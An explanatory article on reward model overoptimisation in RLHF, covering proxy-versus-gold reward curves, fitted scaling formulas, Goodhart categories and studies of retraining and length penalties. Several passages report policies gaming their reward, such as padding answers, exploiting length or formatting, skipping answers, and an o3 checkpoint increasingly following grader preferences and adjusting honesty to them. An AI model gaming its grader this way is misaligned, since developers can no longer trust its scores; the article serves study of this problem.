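The unit is a harder problem because a proxy can be overconfident. Suppose it scores two answers 2 points apart, but the gold model gives the higher-scored answer in such pairs a 73% probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a lead of only 1 point. Recalibration then multiplies all the proxy's scores by 0.5. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of answers, so best-of-n would select the same answers with or without recalibration.

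Besides recalibrating their proxies, Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. Aouad and colleagues divided gains by a fixed standard deviation of gold reward, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

Coste and colleagues plot gold reward on the left axis and proxy reward on a separate right axis. This makes both curves easy to see, but the distance between them on the page depends on where each axis starts and ends. In the invented example below, the proxy's axis runs from 0 to 3, and the true reward has its own axis. The last three columns give each curve's height as a share of the plot's height.

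| KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy height, axis 0 to 3 | True height, axis 0 to 1.2 | True height, axis 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 33% | 67% | 13% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 67% | 100% | 20% |
| 36 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 83% | 17% |

If the true reward is plotted on an axis from 0 to 1.2, its curve runs above the proxy's for most of the plot and ends slightly below it, even though the proxy reward is then three times the true reward. If the true reward's axis runs from 0 to 6, the gap looks enormous and the true reward's decline almost disappears. Separate axes can also make equal rewards look different. If both rewards rise from 0 to 2, but one axis ends at 2 and the other at 4, the curves end half the plot's height apart.

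Whatever scale the plot uses, the true reward peaks at 16 nats and then falls, losing 17% of its earlier gain (0.2 of 1.2 points). The size of the gap and the point where the curves cross do depend on the scale, so they are meaningful only after recalibration. Coste and colleagues mainly compare gold scores with each other, and the second axis doesn't affect those comparisons.

Converting rewards to win rates can change which policy ranks higher, as well as rescale the axis. Suppose one policy always scores 1 point above its opponent, while another scores 4 points above half the time and 1 point below the other half. The second has the higher average lead, 1.5 points, but it wins only 63% of the time, against 73% for the first. The average reward and win rate curves can therefore peak at different checkpoints of the same run.

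### Why KL does not compare methods

A given KL distance does not represent the same amount of optimisation in best-of-n and PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and also more KL before overoptimisation sets in. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n curves end at 8.4 nats and they cut their PPO curves off at 150, but this does not mean that PPO applied eighteen times as much optimisation, and a peak at a higher KL for PPO does not show that PPO is safer.

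Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest proxy reward from n samples of the reference policy, and it raises proxy reward almost as much as any method can at the same KL. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 answers averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Its KL is 5.9 nats, and no method can average more than 3.44 standard deviations at that KL.

PPO changes the policy step by step, and many of those changes have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in a hundred with "Certainly", and training happens to make every answer open that way. The KL from the reference policy is then at least 4.6 nats, even if the word has no effect on either reward model's score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL gives clean trends within one method but shouldn't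 be used to compare different methods.

The paper also plots gold reward on the vertical axis against proxy reward on the horizontal axis, without KL. Both methods optimise the proxy reward, so proxy reward is another reasonable measure of how much optimisation has taken place. If the two scores share a calibrated scale, a policy whose proxy gains are fully matched by gold gains moves along the diagonal, and the proxy-true gap is the vertical distance below it.

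In this plot, the curves for PPO and best-of-n were much more similar than when plotted against KL, but they didn't coincide. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher than best-of-n's. PPO had looked slower in every respect on the KL axis, and much of that difference came from increases in KL that raised neither proxy nor gold reward.

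The direct plot avoids errors in estimating KL, but it needs calibrated proxy scores, especially if it compares several reward models. It also doesn't show how far the policy has moved, which a developer needs to know when choosing a KL coefficient or a stopping point.

### What a sound plot reports

Repeated training runs give different curves. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new training method with PPO by varying the KL coefficient and plotting each run's final reward against its final KL. Reward doesn't rise steadily with KL, which the paper attributes to considerable noise in training. With one run per setting, a drop in reward from one point to the next could come from overoptimisation or from noise.

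A study needs several random seeds, for the reward model as well as for the policy. Coste and colleagues averaged three PPO seeds in their main PPO comparison and showed the standard deviation. Elsewhere they used one seed, because the variation had been low, but still averaged the single-model results over five reward models. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean is much wider than the standard deviation suggests. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the interval is about ±0.25, which is wider than many of the differences that such plots display. Individual curves are worth showing too, because averaging runs that peak at different points produces a lower and flatter peak than any of them had.

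The plot needs several checkpoints because you can't tell from a single final score whether a policy is still improving or is past its best. Where a plot ends matters for the same reason. Coste and colleagues cropped their PPO plots for legibility but printed an uncropped version of one in the appendix, so readers can check what happened beyond 150 nats.

The peak true reward is what a developer could get by stopping at the right time, and the final true reward is what they get if they keep training without measuring it. A method can improve the final true reward without improving the peak. Coste and colleagues report that combining several reward models improved best-of-n results by about 75% at n = 12,500 when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. If true reward with the single reward models had already peaked at a smaller n, the advantage would be smaller when comparing each method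 at its own best n.

Finding the best n or checkpoint requires measuring the true reward. Because these measurements are noisy, the highest one is usually a little too high. Choosing the n or checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring its true reward again on another removes that bias.

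## What shape do the two curves take?

In a typical plot, the proxy reward climbs throughout optimisation. The true reward climbs more slowly, flattens out and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the true reward curve that give the position and height of its peak.

### Two formulas for the true reward

Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the reference policy. For best-of-n, the fitted formula is

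true reward = d(a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning with PPO it is

true reward = d(a − b × log d)

Both formulas give zero at the reference policy, because the team shifted the scores to put it there. The gain coefficient a and the loss coefficient b are positive numbers, fitted to each curve. Broadly, a governs the climb and b governs how strongly the curve bends downward. (They also correspond to different kinds of reward model error, the subject of the next section.)

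Since d² is the KL distance, the best-of-n formula is the same as a × √KL − b × KL. The loss grows in proportion to KL and the gain only with its square root, so the loss eventually overtakes the gain. The slope of the curve is a − 2b × d, which reaches zero at

d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b)

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.)

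Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. The true reward then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. Halving b moves the peak to 25 nats and doubles its height to 2.5.

| n | KL (nats) | True reward, b = 0.2 | True reward, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 | 2.50 |

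With b at 0.1, reaching the peak would take too many samples to be practical. A best-of-n plot in which the true reward never falls may therefore end before the peak. Even with b at 0.2, going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 reduces the gain by only 7%, a drop that noise could easily hide.

For PPO, the slope is a − b − b × log d. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b × exp(a/b − 1)

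The exponential makes this peak very sensitive to the coefficients. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats and its height is 1.79. Lowering b by 10% moves the peak to 35 nats and raises its height to 2.13. The same change would increase the KL of a best-of-n peak by only 23%. Someone who fits the PPO formula to the early part of a run and uses it to decide when to stop could miss the peak by a wide margin.

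The PPO curve also falls more gently after its peak. At twice the KL of the peak, it has lost 8% of its peak reward, compared with 17% for best-of-n. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak, and the PPO curve at about seven times. These ratios are the same for any positive a and b.

The PPO formula must be wrong near the reference policy. Its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, whereas true reward should grow roughly in proportion to d for small changes to the policy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and tried alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula predicted the rest of the curve substantially worse. Replacing log d with a power of d adds a third coefficient, and the best fits used small powers, which behave much like a logarithm. The team chose the logarithm because it fitted the measured range,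 without a theory that predicts it.

### How well the formulas predict

The team settled on the best-of-n formula when their data went up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. Only then did they run the experiment with n as high as 60,000, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. The added range is smaller than the sample counts make it seem, because going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 increases d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

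For PPO, the researchers fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and tested the prediction against the rest. This test is weaker evidence, because they had already seen the whole curves when they chose the formula.

All the fitted curves come from the same set of prompts, used for InstructGPT, and mostly from default PPO settings. Results on WebGPT's question-answering task looked similar. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the PPO formula also describes win rates for methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

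The proxy curves were harder to fit with a formula. For best-of-n they look almost straight when plotted against d, but they bend slightly, and a straight line fitted them poorly. Fitting the true-reward formulas to the proxy scores gave much smaller values of b, and the resulting curves systematically underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL. Gao and colleagues left this problem to later work. Without a reliable formula for the proxy reward, developers can't calculate the gap between proxy and true reward in advance, so they can't predict how far the proxy will overstate the gains.

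### Reward model size

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size changed a coefficient by about the same amount. For PPO, a single value of a worked for every size, and only b fell. Under the peak formulas, a smaller b with the same a means a later and higher peak. b can't keep falling this way forever, because it would reach zero and the true reward would never peak.

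Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar benefit with a newer kind of reward model. Their proxies were language models that read two short stories and wrote a verdict on which was better. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on story rankings inferred from Reddit votes, supplied the true reward. They trained the policies with online DPO, which repeatedly samples two answers from the current policy and makes the proxy's preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

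When the proxies gave verdicts without reasoning first, a 4-billion-parameter policy earned the highest true reward with the largest proxy tested, which had 14 billion parameters. In a fit across the runs, each doubling of the proxy's size added 136 Elo points, roughly the lead that wins 69% of comparisons. When the proxies wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, the 8-billion-parameter proxy did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Each combination had only one training run, so this reversal could be noise.

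### The number of comparisons

Training the reward model on more data also gives a higher true reward and less overoptimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the coefficients a and b varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

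Reward models trained on small datasets appear to have been limited by too little data rather than too few training steps. The team tested this by comparing four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, with no change in the true reward after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.655, and the true reward was substantially higher.

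Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. The team warns that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results and may be peculiar to their setup. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may also be peculiar to it. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with at least 0.6 billion parameters on as few as 600 comparisons, and their results follow a smooth rising curve so closely that a flat stretch below 2,000 is unlikely. Their proxies started from much newer language models, which may need fewer examples to learn what a good answer looks like.

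### Policy size

Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger policy exploits the reward model's weaknesses sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. They got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

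One suggested explanation treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy would then be a more accurate starting belief about how people write, but it would be updated on the evidence in the same way. The experiment used only two policy sizes, so it could easily have missed a trend.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds three larger policies, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The policies trained on the verdicts of a small language model, which checked their answers to medical prompts against a list of criteria. All three reached similar proxy rewards, but the larger ones scored higher with a separate reference panel, which served as the true reward. As training went on, the small model marked more and more criteria as met that the panel judged unmet. Among the newly credited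 criteria, the share that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

The evidence from Raychev and colleagues is mixed. With proxies that reasoned before their verdicts, the true reward peaked around training step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for the 4-billion one, and near the end of the run, at about step 460, for two smaller policies. The 4-billion-parameter policy then showed the familiar separation between steps 320 and 460, as its rating from its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. With proxies that gave only a verdict, however, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450.

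These peaks are measured in training steps, so they don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues' result, which concerns KL. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have covered the same KL distance in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues can't tell whether it did, because their saved KL values had been smoothed in a way they could no longer fully reconstruct, and they chose not to fit a KL law to them.

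### How much reward the comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of data directly. They asked how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL from the reference policy is at most K, and how large K should be for a given M. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

The result comes from a simplified model with a large stock of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of the answers admissible. The reference policy chooses among the admissible answers without regard to reward. The optimised policy chooses after seeing the results of M comparisons, but whoever picked the pairs to compare knew neither the rewards nor the prompt. Under these conditions,

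gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K doesn't depend on the amount of data. Rewards for the reference policy's answers are normally distributed, so answers with very high rewards are rare. A policy can raise its average reward only by making those rare answers common, which increases KL. The limit is the √(2 × KL) given earlier for the square-root axis, multiplied by σ because reward is no longer measured in standard deviations.

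The limit set by M holds however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are admissible for a given prompt. Even with the exact rewards for all of them, a policy could do no better than pick the best one. The best of m independent normal draws averages at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, and replacing m with 1 + 2pM gives the limit. The 1 allows for choosing none of the compared answers. Noisy labels can't provide more information than the rewards themselves, so the limit also holds for them.

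A policy can come close to these limits. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses all M comparisons and, if the labels are noiseless, ranks the answers completely. If K is large enough, choosing the highest-ranked admissible answer then gains about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). When M is large, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit, because the logarithm of √M is half that of M.

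If p is 1%, the limit from the data is 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it. In KL terms, each doubling of the data supports another 0.7 nats of optimisation. For best-of-n, KL is roughly log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM). Nobody knows p for a real dataset, though, so we can use this rule as a guide to how the budget should grow with the data, but not to set its value.

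The theory concerns the height of the peak and doesn't explain the fall after it, since the limit stays flat once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). It also assumes an ideal proxy, whose score for each answer is the average true reward given the comparisons. The average gap between proxy and true reward is therefore zero, even for the answers that score highest. Real reward models also score answers that nobody compared, and the theory represents this generalisation only through the share p.

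### How well the data law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using 2 to 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts and recorded that peak reward. They then fitted four functions of M, each with a free starting level and slope, to the peaks of ten proxies. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak reward that each function accounts for. "Reweighting" is their imitation of KL-penalised training.

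| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't clearly separate √(log M) from log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, log M fitted about as well as √(log M) with noiseless labels and slightly better with noisy ones, though the differences weren't statistically significant. √(log M) fitted significantly better for both larger proxies with noiseless labels.

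The two functions are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If both are scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at 30 million comparisons, their predictions for the gain over the smallest dataset would differ by only about 10%. The choice between them hardly matters when deciding how many labels to buy, because with either one, each doubling of the data adds a small and roughly constant amount.

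The fit also isn't strong evidence for the theory behind it. The gold rewards weren't normally distributed on any of the four prompts the team examined. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, so there were fewer very good answers than the theory assumes. The team tested the dependence on M at the best n for each proxy, but did not try fitting the combined formula in M and K.

The reweighting method is also a limited substitute for training a policy with reinforcement learning. It can only redistribute probability among the 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt, so its KL from the reference sample can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. PPO runs often reach a much higher KL and can produce answers that the reference policy would almost never give. Whether the data law also describes the peak of a PPO curve is still unknown.

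### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through, using answers from the current policy, and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Assume also that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b × log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

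true reward = d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds b × d × log k to the true reward. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward in a single round peaks at 1.79, when d = 4.48. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise it to 4.28.

The formula can't hold for every k, because it predicts that the reward grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. This prediction comes from the infinite slope near the reference policy, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues say the prediction must fail below some minimum distance per round, which they did not determine.

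In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they added preferences on 1,000 instructions, labelled by the gold model, and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Most results cover eight random seeds.

The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round, and the true reward at a given KL rose. In the first round, the true reward fell below its starting level once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL, provided that each round restarted from the reference policy. The gains were small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method tried.

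Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, probably in part because the pooled set was larger. By the fourth round, it was four times the size of the newest set alone. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. The amount of data was the same, so the improvement must have come from using answers by a more recent policy, which are closer to the ones the reward model has to score during training.

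The starting point of each round also mattered, and the most reliable choice was to return to the reference policy each time and train it against the improved reward model. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement on average, but the most heavily overoptimised runs did not recover.

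Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from the last, and that arrangement failed here. This isn't quite a fair test of the prediction, because Gao and colleagues' calculation splits one distance into short segments, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran thousands of PPO steps in every round and let the policy overoptimise before retraining the reward model. Stopping each round near its peak might have given a better result, and Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart from the reference policy.

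## Which reward model errors does the gap reveal?

A reward model's error on an answer is the proxy reward minus the true reward, once both are on a common scale. If researchers shift both rewards so that each averages zero on the reference policy's answers, the errors on those answers also average zero. For any later policy π, the proxy-true gap is then

gap(π) = E[proxy reward] − E[true reward] = E[proxy reward − true reward]

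where E averages over prompts and over the answers that π gives. The last expression is the reward model's average error on the current policy's answers. Training can therefore widen the gap without any change to the reward model, by moving the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

A test on held-out comparisons measures error on answers collected before training. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of answer by 4 points and scores all others correctly, and the reference policy gives that kind of answer one time in a thousand. The error then averages 0.004 points on the reference policy's answers, which is too small for most tests to detect. If training raises the share of such answers to 30%, the gap grows to 1.2 points.

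Underrated answers hardly show up in the gap. If the reward model underrates jokes by 2 points and 5% of the reference policy's answers are jokes, training will remove the jokes, which adds 0.1 to the gap. Removing them can't add more than that, even if they were the best answers available. The lost quality lowers the true reward curve, but nobody would notice without a curve from a better reward model to compare it with. Errors in opposite directions also cancel, so a gap of zero doesn't mean every score is right.

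*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the same difference for a single answer but subtracts in the other order, so its "proxy gap" is negative when the reward model scores the answer too high.

Gao and colleagues use the size of the gap to judge how far the policy exploits the proxy. Several kinds of error could produce a gap of the same size. To distinguish these errors, they use Scott Garrabrant's four categories of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

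### Independent noise

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy reward is the true reward plus noise that has nothing to do with quality. Answers with high scores are then partly good and partly lucky. If true reward and noise are both normally distributed and average zero, an answer with a given score has

expected true reward = score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true reward and N is the variance of the noise. The fraction is a regression slope: the covariance between true reward and score is V, because the noise is independent, and the variance of the score is V + N. Gao and colleagues prove the formula for normal noise and show that it holds approximately for any noise confined to a narrow enough range.

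With V = 1 and N = 0.5, the fraction is 2/3. An answer scored 3 above average is worth 2 on average, and one scored 4.5 above average is worth 3. The gap widens from 1 to 1.5, but the true reward keeps rising. Under these assumptions, noise can never make the true reward turn down. Since the gold reward in their experiments did turn down, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise broke the assumptions or that another kind of error was at work. (Heavy-tailed noise, in which enormous errors are fairly common, can produce a downturn, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows.)

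*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the example, that means multiplying every score by 2/3. The answer that scored 3 then scores 2, its true value, and the gap disappears. Gao and colleagues recalibrated their proxies in roughly this way.

But recalibration doesn't recover the quality lost to noise. A proxy score of 3 is 2.45 standard deviations above average, about what the best of 85 samples would reach. Choosing the best of those samples with a perfect proxy would have raised true reward by 2.45 points, while the noisy proxy raises it by 2. After recalibration, independent noise mainly makes true reward climb more slowly. If a large gap remains, some other error is probably involved.

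### Answers unlike the training data

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces answers outside the range in which the proxy tracked quality. For example, imagine that a reward model's training comparisons contain answers of 100 to 300 words, and that within this range each extra 100 words adds a point of quality. The reward model learns this rule and applies it at any length. Above 300 words, though, each extra 100 words costs half a point. If the reference policy's answers are all 200 words long, the rewards are:

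| Length in words | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 600 | 4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The gap appears only when the answers pass 300 words, and then it grows quickly while the true reward falls. Recalibrating on answers of 100 to 300 words wouldn't help, because the scores are correct there. The change would be more gradual in a plot averaged over many prompts, because answers to different prompts leave the familiar range at different times.

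*Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate. In other experiments with the same prompts, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies give very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, markdown formatting and emojis as features that policies exploit.

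A reward model can also fail by leaving out something that matters. If its score doesn't depend on accuracy, for example, training can trade accuracy for anything that raises the score. Gao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which such an omission leads, under certain conditions, to an unlimited loss of true reward.

### Features that go with quality without causing it

In causal Goodhart, the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Well-informed answers may be longer on average, so a reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores. Adding words to a poorly informed answer then raises its score without making it better.

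The harm done by a reward model that favors long answers depends on how the answers get longer. Best-of-n chooses among answers sampled from the reference policy, and the longer ones tend to be better informed. PPO can teach the policy to pad its answers, which makes them longer without making them better informed.

Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. The gap widens, but the true reward can keep rising if the proxy also rewards something that improves answers. Unlike the regressional gap, the gap that padding opens later won't disappear if researchers recalibrate on the reference policy's answers, where length and quality still go together. The true reward can also fall if the padding annoys readers or replaces useful content.

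### Deliberate manipulation

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. They advised caution about extrapolating their fitted curves, which might stop holding once models could.

More recent models do respond to what they have learned about their graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. One copy's documents said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' code shows whose preference the model follows.

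The researchers applied this test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The model increasingly followed the grader's preference as reinforcement learning went on, while differences between the other authorities stayed near zero. At the late checkpoint, the model's honesty in two tests also depended heavily on whether the documents had described graders that reward honesty or finishing the task by any means.

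The study weakens the 2022 assumption that models can't take their evaluator into account. But it doesn't show a policy deceiving a learned reward model, and following a grader's preferences isn't the same as manipulating the grader.

A policy can deliberately manipulate its reward without leaving a recognisable trace in the two curves. If it can work out what both the proxy and the gold model score highly, it can produce outputs that satisfy both, and the curves rise together. The curves look similar when the gold model shares the proxy's errors, but in that case the two models agree because of their training data, not because the policy found outputs that both score highly.

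### Reading the coefficients a and b

Gao and colleagues link these categories to the coefficients of their fitted curves. The proxy reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of KL, so they compare its slope with a, the gain coefficient of the true reward, and interpret the difference as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute b, the loss coefficient, mostly to extremal Goodhart.

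On this interpretation, b falls as reward models grow because larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately. Retraining the reward model partway through optimisation would reduce the losses from b but not the regressional losses.

The experiments didn't test this interpretation. Gao and colleagues fitted two numbers to each curve but didn't separately measure noise or failure on unfamiliar answers. Heavy-tailed noise, for instance, could bend the true reward curve downward, and this would show up in b. Comparing the slopes also requires a reliable slope for the proxy curve, but a straight line fitted that curve poorly.

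A further problem with the PPO formula is that changing the unit of KL moves part of the b × log d term into a. For the earlier curve, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, measuring KL in bits instead of nats makes the distance d, the square root of KL, 1.2 times as large. The same curve then has a = 0.89 and b = 0.33. Rescaling alone would have reduced a to 0.83, and the other 0.06 comes from the b × log d term. In the best-of-n formula, changing the unit rescales a and b separately, without mixing them.

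### Reading a pair of curves

Something other than an error in the reward model can also explain any pattern in the two curves. In the table, the proxy reward rises throughout.

| What happens to the true reward | Likely state of the reward model | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises together with the proxy | Little error on the answers reached so far | Weak optimisation or a large beta has kept the policy close to the reference |
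| Rises, but the gap widens | Independent noise, or reliance on a feature that doesn't cause quality | The two rewards are on different scales |
| Levels off | Further proxy gains come mostly from such features | The true measure is near its ceiling, such as accuracy close to 100% |
| Falls | Failure on unfamiliar answers, or a feature that displaces quality | The true reward is noisy, and the study has few prompts or only one run |
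| Never moves | The proxy rewards something unrelated to quality, or gains and losses cancel | The true measure is too noisy or too coarse to register a change |

In the first case, a bad reward model can look good because the policy may not have moved far from where it started. Curves that agree at a KL of 2 nats may not agree at 20. A large beta can't easily explain the third case, because a policy that has stopped moving also stops gaining proxy reward.

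Scale is the easiest of these explanations to check, because recalibration needs no new training. A true reward that falls or stays flat is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on what that reward measures.

### A flat curve that hid a collapse

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy reward was a hand-written formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, which were standardized and then weighted 1, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. The formula did not depend on whether the answer was right. They also logged a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response with no readable answer.

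The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, a decline that neither reward curve shows.

The true reward curve stayed flat under this scoring rule because the trained model gave far fewer wrong answers as well as far fewer right ones. Before training, the model gave a readable answer to 90% of the test questions (50% of all questions right, 40% wrong), so its average true reward was 0.10. After training, it gave a readable answer to only 10.9% (7.2% right, 3.7% wrong), for an average of about 0.03.

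The proxy reward rose with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in the 256-token limit on each response. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, so many responses were probably cut off before they reached it. The policy may also have learned to avoid answering, and Sahoo and Shenk say a test with a higher limit would settle the question. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the questions it answered, but it answered only about 35, too few to show whether its legal ability had changed.

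The study used one model and one seed, and a learned reward model might well have penalised a missing answer. The study still shows that the choice of true reward can hide a failure.

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "Confidence Theater Score", designed to measure how much a response looks like a lawyer's work. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. If it had served as the true reward, both curves would have risen.

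### Removing one error can enlarge another

When a gap comes from a known feature such as length, developers often subtract a penalty for that feature from the proxy reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy may then exploit a different feature.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four seeds per setting. The largest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. It also raised the model's expressed confidence in its answers from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had been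 before RLHF, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because qualifications add words, and that reward models tend to give high scores to the confident statements that remain. Part of the loss in accuracy may simply be because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. Either way, someone checking only average length would have concluded that the correction worked.

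They also re-tested a published method for removing length bias. Across all the answers in one dataset, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of those four the correlation was stronger than the original. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the overall figure was misleading about what the reward model would select.

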